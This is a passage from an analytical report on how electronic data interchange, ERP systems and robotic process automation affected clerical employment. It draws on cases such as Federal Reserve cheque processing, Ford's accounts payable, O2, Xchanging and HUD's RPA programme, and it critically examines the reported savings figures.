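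Later forecasts don't separate out clerical staff either. The Securities Industry Association's *SIA T+1 Business Case* (2000) argued for settling US trades one business day after the trade instead of three, mainly to reduce risk and keep American markets competitive. The association expected firms to spend $8 billion and save $2.7 billion a year, according to WatersTechnology's *Waters' T+1 Conference*.

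US markets moved to next-day settlement only in 2024, and the first effect was to increase staffing needs. In a survey by the bank Citi, 52% of banks and brokers reported an effect on their headcount. XM's *Faster US settlement hit harder than expected, Citi survey says* quotes Citi's explanation that firms had preferred hiring to automation, which left them with large volumes of exceptions to handle by hand. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street's T+1 switch isn't going as smoothly as hoped* reported that about 38% of respondents were moving staff, often to bring their working hours closer to the new deadlines. A year later, Citi's *Securities Services Evolution 2025* (2025) found 48% still running projects to improve their operations for the change. A shorter deadline leaves less time to repair each mistake, so a firm may need more people on duty even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

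The data on cheque clearing are closer to a before-and-after count. The Federal Reserve Banks, the regional arms of the US central bank, process cheques for commercial banks. The table uses figures from the Federal Reserve (2003) and its updates of August 2004 and May 2006.

| Date | Staff in the cheque service | Cheques handled in the year before | Cheques per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | about 5,000 | 17 billion | 3.4 million |
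| August 2004 | about 4,300 | 14 billion | 3.3 million |
| May 2006 | about 3,400 | 11 billion | 3.2 million |

The Reserve Banks cut their cheque service staff by almost a third in just over three years because Americans were writing fewer cheques and paying by card or electronic transfer instead. New technology was behind that shift, but it did not make the cheque service more productive, as each worker handled slightly fewer cheques than before.

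A law that took effect in October 2004 made it easier for banks to exchange images of cheques instead of the paper. By March 2010, the Federal Reserve (2010) reported, almost 99% of the items it processed were images, and the number of offices processing paper had fallen from 45 to one. According to its budget review for 2010, the Federal Reserve had reduced its cheque staff by 3,130 since 2005. It had employed about 3,800 people on cheques in May 2005 (Federal Reserve, 2005), so more than four-fifths of the posts went. If cheque volume had kept falling at its earlier rate, it would have roughly halved in five years. Images, and the office closures they made possible, probably explain much of the remaining job losses.

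This is strong evidence that the number of jobs fell, but not all of the lost work was clerical data transfer, since much of the old work was sorting and transporting paper. The evidence also doesn't show how many people the Reserve Banks dismissed. The first round of closures in 2003 affected almost 1,300 posts at sites that were to stop processing cheques, but the banks planned to add about 900 posts at other sites and expected to manage some of the reduction through attrition and reassignment.

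Handling a larger share of documents electronically does not always reduce costs. *Tax Administration* (2002), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, examined the Internal Revenue Service between 1997 and 2000. Electronic tax returns rose from 23 million to 41 million a year, while spending on processing returns rose by 16%, or 11% after inflation.

GAO found several reasons. Taxpayers filed more returns in total, so paper returns fell by only 7 million while electronic returns rose by 18 million. Filings of the simplest paper form fell by 23% and those of the most complex by 1%, which left clerks with the returns that took longest. About 32 million paper returns still arrived in the busiest two weeks of each year, and the IRS had to hire for that peak. Most people who filed electronically also mailed a signed paper form. The IRS also added checks, such as verifying the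 second spouse's Social Security number on joint returns. Four of these changes required an extra 584.5 million keystrokes, or about 37 years of full-time typing.

Electronic filing still appears to have saved work and money. The IRS estimated that it would need another 3,150 full-time equivalents in 2002 if the 50 million individual returns it expected electronically came on paper, which is about eight minutes of work per return. GAO did not verify this estimate, which counts posts the IRS avoided adding rather than posts it cut. In 2023 the IRS spent $8.65 to process a standard individual return on paper and $0.23 on an electronic one, MeriTalk reported. The IRS now has contractors scan some of the remaining paper, including 3.7 million business returns in the 2026 filing season, over eight times as many as a year earlier, according to FedScoop.

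Most of the evidence on order entry concerns what firms could do. INPUT listed order-entry clerks among the entirely clerical positions that companies could eliminate, but did not estimate how many companies had eliminated them. Its better examples are of people who kept their jobs. Delivery drivers at the snack maker Frito-Lay had spent a day or more each week accounting for stock and reporting deliveries, and electronic records cut that to less than two hours. At a plant of the computer maker Digital Equipment, a buyer with less paperwork had time to learn from a supplier that a small change to a component would make it easier to build. The company's engineers then redesigned the product.

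Few researchers set out to measure changes in the number of clerks. Clemons and Row (1988), in *A strategic information system*, studied how Economost, a drug wholesaler's electronic ordering system and one of the most cited cases of the period, affected profits, market share and competition. Firms often introduced EDI as part of a larger change, such as a new way of restocking shops or paying suppliers, so they had no separate figure for the typing it removed. INPUT found that users and vendors generally agreed that EDI reduced clerical labour, but in many cases they couldn't account for the time saved.

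### The work that integration created

INPUT concluded that EDI shifted demand for labour from clerical to technical work. Someone has to map each field in one system to a field in another, watch the queues, and change the mapping when either system changes. This work is the *M* in the earlier formula, and it depends more on how many systems a firm has and how often they change than on how many invoices it receives.

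Figures on the size of this work are scarce too. The company in McKeen and Smith's discussions whose code consisted mostly of links spent 30–40% of its development time building interfaces, equivalent to 15 to 20 people in a department of 50 developers. This is only one company, and probably a bad case, since the managers were discussing integration because they found it difficult. Two other companies set up a permanent team for each broker to design the interfaces, document them and run the software. At least one created a new job, the business process analyst, for people who understood both the software and the work it supported. A clerk who knew why purchasing and the warehouse used different codes would have met the second requirement.

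Repairing errors is closer to the old clerical work, and it can continue after paper cheques are gone. The Reserve Banks call it "check adjustments", and in 2003 they did it at 43 locations. The Federal Reserve (2008) announced that it would move all its paper cheque processing to Cleveland. It expected the adjustments work to take longer to consolidate, because electronic cheques also had errors that people needed to correct.

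## Enterprise resource planning systems

An ERP system makes much of the traffic that middleware carries unnecessary, because purchasing, the warehouse and accounts all work in one database.

Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, put the cost of a typical ERP installation at about $15 million. If an accounts clerk cost a firm $30,000 a year at the time, even a system with no running costs would have had to save the work of 50 clerks for ten years to pay for itself from clerical savings alone. Few accounts departments were that big, so most buyers were probably counting on other benefits too, such as smaller inventories.

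### How one entry serves three departments

Suppose the firm that ordered 40 chairs at £90 each now has an ERP system. The buyer picks the supplier and the product from lists that the whole firm shares, and enters the quantity. Those lists already include the supplier's account number and the code for the type of expense, so the accounts clerk no longer has to look them up.

When the chairs arrive, the warehouse clerk opens the same order on a screen and enters 38. The system adds 38 chairs to the stock record and posts £3,420 to the general ledger, the firm's main set of accounts, as goods received but not yet invoiced.

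When the supplier's invoice for £3,600 arrives, someone still has to type it in, unless the supplier sends it by EDI. The system does the three-way match itself. Firms usually set a tolerance, the largest difference the system will allow. If this firm's tolerance is 2%, the system blocks the payment, because the invoice is about 5% more than the value of the chairs in the warehouse. A clerk has to find out what happened to the other two chairs. Once the clerk enters the £180 credit note, the amounts agree, and the system records a debt of £3,420 to the supplier and schedules the payment.

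| Step | Separate systems | ERP system | Ford's redesigned process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Buyer types it and sends accounts a copy | Buyer enters it once | Buyer enters it once |
| Receipt | Warehouse clerk types it into another system | Warehouse clerk enters the quantity against the order | Receiving clerk checks the goods against the order and accepts them |
| Invoice | Accounts clerk types it | Accounts clerk types it, or it arrives by EDI | None |
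| Match | Accounts clerk compares three documents | System compares three records | Computer compares two records |
| Mismatch | Accounts clerk investigates | Accounts clerk investigates | Receiving clerk returns goods that nobody ordered |

The system takes over most of the copying and comparing, but the clerk still investigates the exceptions. Some invoices, such as electricity bills, have no purchase order to match, so a clerk has to code them and find a manager to approve them. The firm can reduce exceptions by widening its tolerance, but at 6% it would have paid £180 for two chairs it never received.

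A shared database also spreads mistakes that might have stayed in one department if the systems were separate. If the warehouse clerk types 28 instead of 38, the stock record is ten chairs short, the ledger is wrong by £900 and the system blocks even a correct invoice. Hitt and colleagues warn that in highly integrated systems, minor errors by users can quickly affect the whole enterprise.

### What Ford changed

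Ford's accounts payable department is the best-known case of a shared database cutting clerical jobs. Hammer describes a database of purchase orders, not a packaged ERP system, which would have been much broader, covering finance, personnel and sales.

Ford's managers worked out that, even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, their department was five times as big as it should be. That implies a target of roughly 100 people, whereas their original plan for a 20% cut would have left 400. The 75% cut that Hammer reports would leave about 125 if Ford achieved it across the whole department.

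Ford replaced its unwritten rule of paying when the invoice arrived with a rule of paying when the goods arrived. Under the old rule, each purchase was described in Ford's order, Ford's receipt and the supplier's invoice, and the invoice could contradict the other two. Under the new rule, Ford could take the price from its order and the quantity from its receipt, and the computer had to match only the part number, unit of measure and supplier code. It didn't have to match the quantity, presumably because Ford paid for whatever it accepted. Matching the unit of measure would catch a mistake such as a supplier reading an order for 40 chairs as 40 boxes of two.

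The redesign needed cooperation from people outside accounts payable. Hammer says Ford found it futile to change that department alone, since the mismatches began in purchasing and receiving. Receiving clerks had to make a new decision at the dock, and suppliers had to trust Ford's count. A car maker can ask suppliers for that trust more easily than a firm buying 40 chairs can.

Hammer's wider argument was that companies had wasted their computers on speeding up processes designed for paper. One insurer estimated that people worked on an application for only 17 minutes of the 22 days it spent in the company's offices. Faster typing could shorten only those 17 minutes. At another insurer, Mutual Benefit Life, an application might go through 30 steps and 19 people in five departments. The company switched to having a single "case manager" handle each application from start to finish, using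 software that could draw on all the relevant systems. Typical turnaround fell from 5–25 days to 2–5 days. The company eliminated 100 field office positions, and the case managers could handle more than twice the previous volume of new applications.

Hammer, however, ran a consulting firm, and his article drew partly on work with another consultancy, the Index Group. According to strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*, Index's researchers collected stories of redesigned workflows, including Ford's, which became the basis of a consulting practice. Because they were selling the method, Hammer and Index had little reason to look for cases where it failed.

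Hammer doesn't say what Ford's new process cost. His 75% staff reduction applies only to the parts of Ford that had adopted the process, a qualification that strategy+business omits when it says that Ford eliminated three-fourths of its accounts payable staff. The 20% reduction was a forecast for a plan that Ford abandoned, so nobody knows what computerising the old process would have achieved. Ford was also looking for savings in many departments during a slump in the car industry, and might have cut some of these posts anyway.

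Still, the explanation is convincing, because the new process removed the document that caused many of the mismatches. One would expect that change to greatly reduce the number of clerks, even if the exact figure is unreliable.

### The 70% failure rate

Hammer named his approach reengineering and called it "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result". The usual estimate is that 70% of reengineering projects failed. Bain & Company, a consultancy, attributes this figure to Hammer but cites no study. According to the magazine strategy+business, a series of studies in the early 1990s established that at least 70% of projects had made things worse, but it doesn't name any of the studies.

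Failing to meet a goal is different from making things worse. A project that aimed to cut costs by 75% and cut them by 25% has done only the first. Bain also had a commercial reason to repeat the 70% failure figure, because it was offering its own approach as a way to turn that risk into near-certain success. Many projects clearly did disappoint their sponsors, but the 70% figure is no better than a guess at how many.

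Companies also attributed job cuts to reengineering when no redesign had produced them. Thomas Davenport, one of the movement's founders, told strategy+business about advising the telephone company Pacific Bell around 1994. The company announced that reengineering would lead to 10,000 layoffs, but Davenport thought its new processes were not nearly developed enough for anyone to tell how many people they would need.

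Bain describes a maker of over-the-counter medicines that did the opposite. It redesigned its European headquarters, and the new design implied halving the staff of several departments. The company was making healthy profits, and its managers were reluctant to cut that many jobs. They cut personnel by 25% and moved people into work that would bring in revenue. The number of jobs cut would therefore overstate the effect of the new process at Pacific Bell and understate it at the medicine company.

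### Firms before and after ERP

Hitt and colleagues had much better data than the reengineering consultants. They obtained SAP America's records of every R/3 licence it sold between 1986 and 1998 and matched them to the accounts of listed US companies. R/3 was the most widely used ERP package at the time. The matched data contained 24,037 yearly observations, of which 4,069 came from about 350 firms that adopted the software.

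Firms that adopted ERP systems were between 2.3% and 4.2% more productive than other firms, after allowing for industry, year, labour and capital. Their stock market value was also about 13% higher for the same assets, but the gap fell to under 3% among large firms after allowing for spending on computers.

Good firms may be more likely to buy ERP systems, so Hitt and colleagues also compared adopters with their own earlier performance. Productivity rose by 3.6% during installation and fell by 4.7% afterwards, a net change of about −1%, which could easily be due to chance. They had few observations from after installation, which took 21 months on average, so the study can't show whether productivity later recovered. The higher market values suggest that investors expected it to recover.

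None of this measures jobs. The closest figure is sales per employee, which rose during installation, but a firm can raise that figure by selling more, employing fewer people or paying an outside company to run its payroll. The study concludes that SAP's product pays off on average. SAP America supplied the data, and one of the study's authors, Wu, was the SAP liaison at Drexel University. These ties don't invalidate the results, but they are relevant when judging them.

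In *Econometric case studies*, Kalmi, Jones and Kauhanen (2008) examine the first months of an ERP system at a Finnish retail chain with 47 establishments. The chain staggered the introduction during 2004, which helps to separate the effect of the software from that of a bad month for the whole chain. The researchers combined financial records with interviews, two surveys of department managers and one survey of employees.

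Jones, Kalmi and Kauhanen (2011) found in *Firm and Employee Effects of an Enterprise Information System* that after establishments switched to the system, sales and inventory turnover (how quickly a shop sells its stock) both fell by 7% at first and took 6 to 12 months to recover. Sales recovered faster where employees had received broader training. Inventory turnover recovered faster in establishments that switched later, perhaps because they could learn from earlier adopters' mistakes.

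The 2008 report describes many problems in using the system, which at first significantly increased employees' work. An earlier version of the paper, by Jones, Kalmi and Kauhanen (2010), adds that jobs became more difficult and involved more multitasking. As the problems eased, the extra work diminished and motivation improved. In *From Managers to Employees to Customers*, Menguc, Auh and Uslu (2025) studied retail stores early in an ERP installation and found that managers' extra workload indirectly spread to their employees.

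A firm that cut clerical posts on the day its ERP system went live would therefore do so when it needed people most. However, these studies are about shops and measure workload rather than the number of posts.

### Employee numbers in Spain and Chile

Esteves Sousa and Bohorquez Lopez examined headcount in *ERP Impact on Number of Employees and Personnel Costs*. From a leading ERP vendor's list of small and medium-sized customers in Spain, they found 168 with complete accounts between 1997 and 2005. All 168 adopted the software at some point, so they compared years with it to years without it.

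They report that ERP reduced the number of employees and increased personnel costs. Their model for headcount was, in simplified form:

ln(employees) = 0.80 · ln(personnel costs) − 0.107 · ERP + other terms

The ERP variable is 1 in years when the firm used an ERP system and 0 in years when it did not. Its coefficient of −0.107 means that, for the same personnel spending, ERP use is associated with about 10% fewer employees, each of whom costs more on average. It does not mean that a firm with ERP employs 10% fewer people overall.

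In a separate equation, ERP raised the personnel bill by an estimated 14% for given revenue and assets. In the headcount equation, a 14% higher bill goes with about 11% more employees, which almost exactly cancels the 10% reduction. Together, the equations suggest that a firm of a given size employed about as many people with ERP as without it, and paid each about 14% more. This calculation is rough because the equations allow for firm size in different ways.

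Esteves Sousa and Bohorquez Lopez suggest that costs rose because firms needed people with broader skills to get the most out of the system. That may be true, but their equations do not control for the calendar year. Firms that adopted ERP kept it, so the years with ERP were on average later, when wages were generally higher. Ordinary pay rises could therefore explain much of the increase.

Without statistical adjustment, the typical firm in the sample grew from about 72 employees in 1997 to about 105 in 2005. The accounts give only total employment, so they don't show whether the firms had fewer accounts clerks and more salespeople. Esteves Sousa and Bohorquez Lopez thought administrative and IT staff were probably the most affected, and hoped to get separate figures for them.

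*Does the Adoption of Complex Software Impact Employment Composition* (Almeida, Fernandes and Viollaz, 2017) has figures for administrative workers. It uses a survey of 1,852 Chilean firms in 2007 and 2013 that asked about "complex software", meaning packages for managing clients, production or the business. This category includes ERP systems but is broader.

A growing firm may buy software and hire clerks at the same time without one causing the other. To account for this, Almeida and colleagues used the spread of home computers in each region. They reasoned that it reflects cheaper and more familiar technology but that no single firm can influence it. They gave it more weight in industries that already relied heavily on telecommunications, and estimated how employment changed in firms whose region and industry made them more likely to adopt the software.

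The number of administrative workers rose in firms that adopted complex software, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. Administrative workers' share of employment did not clearly change. The strongest effect was among production workers, where the share of skilled workers fell and the share of unskilled workers rose. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the software took over some of the skilled workers' planning, while growth in output increased demand for other staff.

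These estimates are implausibly large. They imply that adopting the software reduced the share of skilled production workers by 58 percentage points, but in 2007 they made up only 23% of employment in the average firm. The link between home computers and software adoption was only about strong enough to meet the usual minimum standard, and estimates that rely on such a weak link can be far too large. Only a quarter of the firms changed their use of complex software between the two years, and slightly more than half of those stopped using it.

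*Software Adoption, Employment Composition, and the Skill Content of Occupations* (Almeida, Fernandes and Viollaz, 2020), the published version, again reports a shift towards administrative and unskilled workers. This is some evidence that business software does not always reduce office employment. It provides little information about data entry in particular, because "administrative workers" covers many jobs and the software did much more than match invoices.

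### The missing count of accounts clerks

None of these researchers counted accounts clerks before and after a firm installed an ERP system. The closest example is Mobil Oil Australia, where the cuts came with a later redesign, not with the ERP system.

Such a count would be hard to interpret, partly because firms rarely install ERP without changing other things too. The software comes with its own way of processing an order, and changing the firm is often easier than changing the software. Allied Waste abandoned its SAP system partly for this reason. Its chief executive complained that SAP expected you to "change your business to go with the way the software works". Hitt and colleagues also cite earlier research that lists the chance to centralise accounts payable and payroll among ERP's main benefits.

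A hypothetical firm has five regional offices with six accounts clerks in each. It installs an ERP system and moves all the work to one office, where 18 clerks can do it. It then hires an outside provider to do the work of eight of them. The firm's own payroll has fallen from 30 clerks to 10, but the work still takes 18 people, so the labour saved is 12 posts, not 20.

Even the loss of the 12 posts has more than one cause. The system now matches invoices that clerks used to match by hand. One large office also needs fewer spare staff than five small ones to cover holidays and the month-end rush. But centralising was easy only because clerks in one place could now see every region's orders.

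Whether to credit those savings to ERP depends on the purpose of the estimate. A manager deciding whether to buy the system should include them if the firm would not otherwise have centralised. An estimate of how much of a clerk's work the software can do should leave them out. To separate the effects of ERP from those of centralisation, a researcher would need firms that centralised without ERP, firms that installed ERP without centralising, and staff numbers from the outside providers. Licence records and company accounts don't include job titles or information about a provider's staff.

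Employees of other firms also do some of the work that ERP creates. According to Hitt and colleagues, consulting made up about 60% of the cost of a typical project, or $9 million of the $15 million.

It is also hard to choose when to count accounts clerks. Firms began to see benefits only after 31 months on average, so a count in the first year may mainly reflect the extra work of learning the system. By the third year, the firm may have grown, changed managers or bought a competitor, any of which could have affected the number of clerks more than the software did.

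## Robotic process automation

ERP systems left some of the copying to people. *Robotic Process Automation* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes a large European energy company that expected its new ERP system to replace the software robots it already had. But the new system required people to complete many processes by hand. The company was short of staff because its business case for the system had assumed large labour savings, so it gave the work to robots instead of hiring.

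An RPA robot uses the same screens as a clerk, so it can work with an ERP system, an old mainframe or a spreadsheet.

### One invoice, screen by screen

Suppose the firm that ordered 40 office chairs still has separate purchasing, warehouse and accounting systems, and uses a robot for the three-way match. The supplier's invoice for £3,600 is a PDF, which a basic RPA robot can't reliably interpret. So a clerk first types the supplier's name, the order number and the amount into a spreadsheet with fixed columns. The robot then follows these steps.

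1. It logs in to all three systems with its own user name and password.
2. It reads the order number from the spreadsheet, types it into the purchasing system's search box and copies the price, £90, from the screen that opens.
3. It opens the same order in the warehouse system and copies the quantity received, 38.
4. It applies a rule that someone wrote beforehand. Here the rule is to accept an invoice if it is within 2% of the value of the goods received.
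5. If the invoice passes, the robot types the details into the accounting system and clicks the button that saves the entry.
6. It checks that the accounting system displays a confirmation number, and copies the number into the spreadsheet.
7. It records each action in a log and moves to the next row.

This invoice is about 5% too high, so the robot skips steps 5 and 6 and puts it on a list of exceptions for a clerk to investigate.

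*Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) describes how Xchanging, a British company that did paperwork for the London insurance market, automated part of its work on premium notes. Brokers sent the company details of premiums in files with no fixed structure. After Xchanging introduced RPA, a person put the details into a standard template, and a software robot checked each request and either created the official premium note or passed the case to a person. The robot processed 25 notes in five minutes, while a person had previously taken two hours and five minutes. The robot's time presumably leaves out the time someone spent filling in the template.

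### Screen scraping and APIs

RPA resembles an older technique called screen scraping, in which users recorded themselves copying data from one screen to another and the software later repeated the same keystrokes and clicks. Screen scraping was notoriously fragile. Neil Wright, a director of the RPA vendor Blue Prism, told Lacity and colleagues that if anybody touched the screen while a scraper was running, it "fell in a heap".

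*Robotic process automation*, a teaching case by Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2017), explains how RPA products differ from earlier recordings. A recording doesn't track how far a case has got, so staff can't use it to find out why a case failed. The RPA products that large firms buy run on servers rather than staff computers, and their scripts consist of separate components, such as logging in to a system or sending an email. Staff can use one log-in component in dozens of processes, so if the log-in screen changes, they only have to correct that component.

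Blue Prism had a commercial reason to stress the difference between RPA and screen scraping, since O2's IT department at first dismissed its product as screen scraping. The difference is real, but both techniques read data from screens, so a redesigned screen can break either one.

With APIs, steps 2 and 3 would be two direct requests for data, and the layout of the screens wouldn't matter.

| | Screen scraping | RPA | API |
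|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets the data | Repeats recorded keystrokes and clicks | Operates the screens with reusable components | Requests the data directly from the other program |
| Who sets it up | Office staff | Trained office staff, with help from IT | Programmers |
| What it requires of the other program | A screen | A screen | An interface that someone has built |

Robotic process automation (RPA) is most useful where nobody has built an interface, or where the process is too small to justify a programmer's time. A firm whose systems already have good APIs has less reason to buy it.

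### Why it was quick to install

O2 tried RPA in 2010 on two simple processes: moving a customer's phone number to a new SIM card and applying a credit to a customer's account. Blue Prism's consultants had both working within two weeks, without changing O2's systems. The robot completed so many transactions so quickly that O2's fraud and security team went looking for an intruder. Wayne Butterfield, the manager in charge of the trial, had not told the IT department about it and nearly lost his job.

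O2 then automated two processes, including the SIM swap, with business process management software it already owned. This kind of software connects to the logic underneath the screens, and programmers have to set it up. The work took three weeks, so RPA was not much faster.

The larger difference was in projected cost. O2 expected RPA for ten processes to pay for itself in ten months, against up to three years for the alternative. Over three years, it projected a net gain of nearly £1 million from RPA and none from the alternative. Lacity and colleagues attribute the gap to the cost of programmers. O2 could run RPA with back-office staff, whom it moved from another team without affecting the department's budget. But those staff could have been improving processes in some other way, so if the projections left out their wages, they made RPA look cheaper than it was.

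Scaling up took longer than the trial. At first, the computers that ran O2's robots were two to three times slower than people, and O2 took about 16 weeks to fix this. The machine that had coordinated 20 robots later failed when O2 had four times as many.

### What breaks a robot

The energy company had to reconfigure a robot whenever a system the robot used gained a new button or menu item. A clerk would find the new button in a few seconds, but a robot that handles 1,000 cases a day may turn all of them into exceptions until someone changes its script.

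Unclear rules cause a different kind of failure, because people make many small judgements without noticing. A robot treats "St. Louis" and "Saint Louis" as different cities unless someone has programmed it to match them. Ann Manning, who worked on inactive insurance claims at Xchanging, supplied the 400 decisions that a robot needed to process them. If she had forgotten one, the robot might have stopped or wrongly closed a claim.

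Documents without a fixed layout are even harder for RPA to handle. One supplier may put the invoice total at the bottom right, while another puts it in the covering email. Xchanging dealt with this by having people fill in templates. In 2015, the energy company hoped that robots would one day read emails and text messages. According to the Federal RPA Community of Practice, 14 of the US government's RPA programmes had added features such as image recognition or machine learning by 2021.

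These limits explain which work firms chose to automate. The energy company looked for high-volume tasks with unambiguous rules, few exceptions and systems that rarely changed, and the clean invoices fit that description.

### The unused bots at HUD

Good evidence about unsuccessful programmes is rare, since neither the vendor nor the customer has much reason to publish it. The best comes from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD started using RPA in October 2018, and in March 2022 its IT office reported that 14 bots were saving 13,644 hours a year. For *HUD’s Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), the inspector general's evaluators questioned the offices that were meant to be using the bots.

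| What the evaluators found | Bots |
|---|---|
| In use | 7 |
| Finished but not yet used | 3 |
| Never used, and abandoned | 2 |
| Counted twice, because they were parts of another bot's process | 2 |

The seven working bots saved about 1,015 hours a year, 7% of the reported figure and roughly half of one full-time job. Using the three finished bots as well might have raised the total to about 2,091 hours, or one full-time job.

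The IT office had no process for measuring what the bots achieved. It relied on estimates other offices had made at the start. One bot saved 24 hours a year, compared with an estimate of 2,100. HUD spent at least $489,885 on another bot, which it expected to save only 100 hours a year. Even if an hour of staff time is worth $50, that bot would take about 98 years to pay for itself, assuming it needed no maintenance.

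At least nine other bots were never finished. HUD depended on contractors to build and repair its bots, under a contract that cost about $1.2 million in its first year. It let the contract lapse in March 2022, and its own staff lacked the skills to repair the bots.

HUD was a small, badly run case, so we can't infer from it what share of RPA programmes fail. But it shows that an estimate made before a bot is built can be far from the result, and many of the success stories rely on such estimates.

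### Telefónica O2

By April 2015 O2 had over 160 robots, counting each software licence as one robot. They handled 15 core processes, including SIM swaps, credit checks and order processing, and completed 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about 35% of all back-office transactions. Some requests that had taken days now took minutes, and calls from customers chasing a request fell by more than 80%. O2 therefore needed fewer people to answer the phone as well, although Lacity and colleagues don't say how many.

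They report a return on investment of between 650% and 800% over three years, but do not show the calculation. The figure is hard to reconcile with others. The 2017 teaching case by Willcocks and colleagues prices a robot at about $13,000 a year. At that price, 160 robots would cost about $2.1 million a year, and a 650% return would require savings of more than $13 million a year. Butterfield described O2's savings as "two, three, or four million", presumably in pounds. O2 may have paid much less as an early customer, or the figures may cover different periods. RPA could still have been a very good investment at half the reported return.

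The estimate by Lacity and colleagues implies that automation saved O2's provider in India 250 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Half of that is the fall in staff from 375 FTEs in 2009 to about 250 in 2015, and the other half is estimated growth from 375 to 500 that automation avoided.

RPA caused only part of the actual fall, because O2 had also been removing and simplifying processes, which reduced headcount by 10%. It isn't clear which staff that percentage refers to. If it refers to the 375 people in India, simplification accounts for 37 or 38 of the 125 posts and RPA for fewer than 90.

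The avoided growth is less certain. If robots did 35% of the transactions, the 250 people did the other 65%. If the robots' transactions would have taken an average amount of time by hand, the provider would have needed about 385 people without the robots (250 / 0.65), not 500. That would have been only ten more people than it had in 2009, so the robots would have avoided almost no growth.

The estimate of 500 can be right only if the automated transactions had taken people nearly twice as long as the rest. That is possible, because O2 automated a process only if it expected to save at least three FTEs, which favours time-consuming work. But O2 also tended to choose simple processes, which take less time per case. The provider's system timed each process to the second, so O2 probably had the data to make a good estimate. Without the calculation, the safest estimate seems to be that automation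 saved between 100 and 250 FTEs.

These figures also do not measure how many people in India lost their jobs. The same provider had about 900 FTEs working for O2 in 2015, including those who handled nearly all its emails and web chats. Some of the back-office clerks may have moved to that work.

### Xchanging and npower

The same research group studied Xchanging and the energy company. The energy company asked for anonymity, but it is probably npower, a British supplier. The Xchanging study lists a paper on npower in the same series, and Blue Prism said in a 2014 press release that npower had used its robots since 2005 for meters, billing and exceptions. The anonymous company also started in 2005 and automated the same kinds of work.

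| | O2 | Xchanging | Energy company (probably npower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in 2015 | Over 160 | 27 | 300 |
| Automated processes | 15 | 14 | About 25 |
| Cases a month | 400,000–500,000 | About 70,000 from the first ten processes | About 1 million |
| Reported financial benefit | 650–800% return over three years | 11–30% lower cost per process | 200% return in one year |
| Reported effect on labour | 250 FTEs in India instead of an estimated 500 | No redundancies expected | Robots do the work of about 600 people |

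Xchanging's managers said they wanted to do more work with the same number of people. Robots completed 93% of the cases in the automated processes, against a target of 80%, and staff dealt with the rest. The company moved some employees to other jobs and hired fewer new employees as people left. For example, when a robot took over inactive insurance claims, some of the claims adjusters moved to work with particular customers and others joined the RPA project.

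A fall in headcount can overstate the effect of RPA, as one process at Xchanging shows. Administering electronic insurance policies had once taken 20 FTEs offshore. Demand for the policies was in terminal decline, and by the time the RPA team arrived the process took seven. The team removed unnecessary steps, automated what it could and reduced the seven to two. RPA therefore accounts for at most five of the 18 FTEs cut, and those five include the effect of removing the unnecessary steps.

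Paul Donaldson, who led the project, expected that attrition and reassignment would not be enough once Xchanging automated on a larger scale. The study ends in June 2015, too early to test this.

At the energy company, two people supervised 300 robots. The robots typically ran for 17 hours a day, so each could do the work of two clerks without working any faster. Some of the work done by these "600 people" was new, such as sending customers more frequent messages about the progress of their requests. Robots also helped to clear a backlog of late bills, alongside hundreds of extra staff brought in for the purpose.

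The company's clearest example of replacing labour was the correction of meter readings. Its mainframe rejected readings that could not be right, such as one lower than the previous quarter's, and 25 to 30 people corrected them. The company planned to have robots apply the fixed rules and people handle the cases that needed judgement, which would reduce full-time-equivalent staff by about 60%. Lacity and colleagues call the project highly successful but don't say how many staff there were afterwards.

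They also say that RPA projects produced a "200 percent reduction in costs". A cost can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that each £1 spent on RPA brought a £2 gain.

The company's business cases separated avoided hiring, redeployment and actual headcount cuts, which many firms add together. The actual cuts came in some of its contracts with outside providers.

In their case studies, Lacity and colleagues saw no layoffs of a client's own staff that were directly attributable to RPA. This is only partly reassuring, because the people most likely to lose work were employed by other companies, often in another country. Blue Prism also sponsored all three studies, and a vendor is unlikely to recommend customers whose projects failed or who had just dismissed their clerks. The studies are best read as evidence of what RPA can do in a well-run programme.

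### The US government's 1.5 million hours

The largest RPA savings with published totals are in the US federal government. *Assessing the State of Federal Robotic Process Automation (RPA)* (2022), an official summary, reports that almost 1,000 automations in 49 programmes created almost 1.5 million hours of capacity, or about 720 full-time years.

It is not clear whether the government saves this many hours every year. The full report by the Federal RPA Community of Practice labels the figure "annualized" in a chart and "cumulative" in the text. The robots do the work of 720 people if the figure is annual, but only about 240 on average if it is a total since the programmes began, nearly three years earlier.

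The difference matters because the programmes also used the labour of about 450 full-time analysts and developers, most of them contractors. If the savings were annual, the government gained a net 270 full-time years. If they were cumulative, it may have used more labour on the bots than they had saved by then, although some of that work went into automations that would only start saving time later.

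The agencies supplied the hours themselves. HUD's figure turned out to be mostly wrong, and GSA could not support its own. HUD's programme was unusually immature, so its result does not show that only 7% of the government's total is real. The GSA Office of Inspector General recommended that GSA measure what each bot saves and track what it costs. An agency needs both figures to work out whether a bot is worth having.

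Officials say employees used the time saved by automation for more valuable work. In GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *GSA’s RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*, GSA's programme manager, James Gregory, said the goal of saving 2,000 hours per automation was meant to free one employee for work such as analysis or customer service, though he added that it was "not always one-to-one".

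Several of the automations in the Community of Practice's report saved a little time for many people, so they could hardly have freed any one employee entirely.

- A Navy bot that enters records of hazardous materials was expected to save about 6,200 hours a year. People had entered the records at more than 70 locations, so the average saving was under two hours a week at each one.
- The Social Security Administration's bots saved over 70,000 hours in the 2021 fiscal year. Spread over 3,000 users, that is about 23 hours each.

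Chase Levinson, who led the Army's financial RPA programme, warned other agencies not to focus too closely on hours saved, because they were hard to turn into lower costs when the work was spread across hundreds of employees. The Army's bots corrected more than 100,000 accounting records and saved an estimated 95,000 hours. Levinson saw more value in using bots to add functions to old systems that would be expensive to change.

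In some cases the saved time clearly became extra output. When the State Department evacuated staff and their families during the COVID-19 pandemic, a bot helped calculate their allowances and saved an estimated 2,000 hours a month. Without it, the department would have had to find about a dozen more people at short notice, or the evacuees would have waited longer for their money. At the Social Security Administration, another bot warns employees before they submit a change to a benefit record that will fail, so they no longer find out the next day and have to enter the change again.

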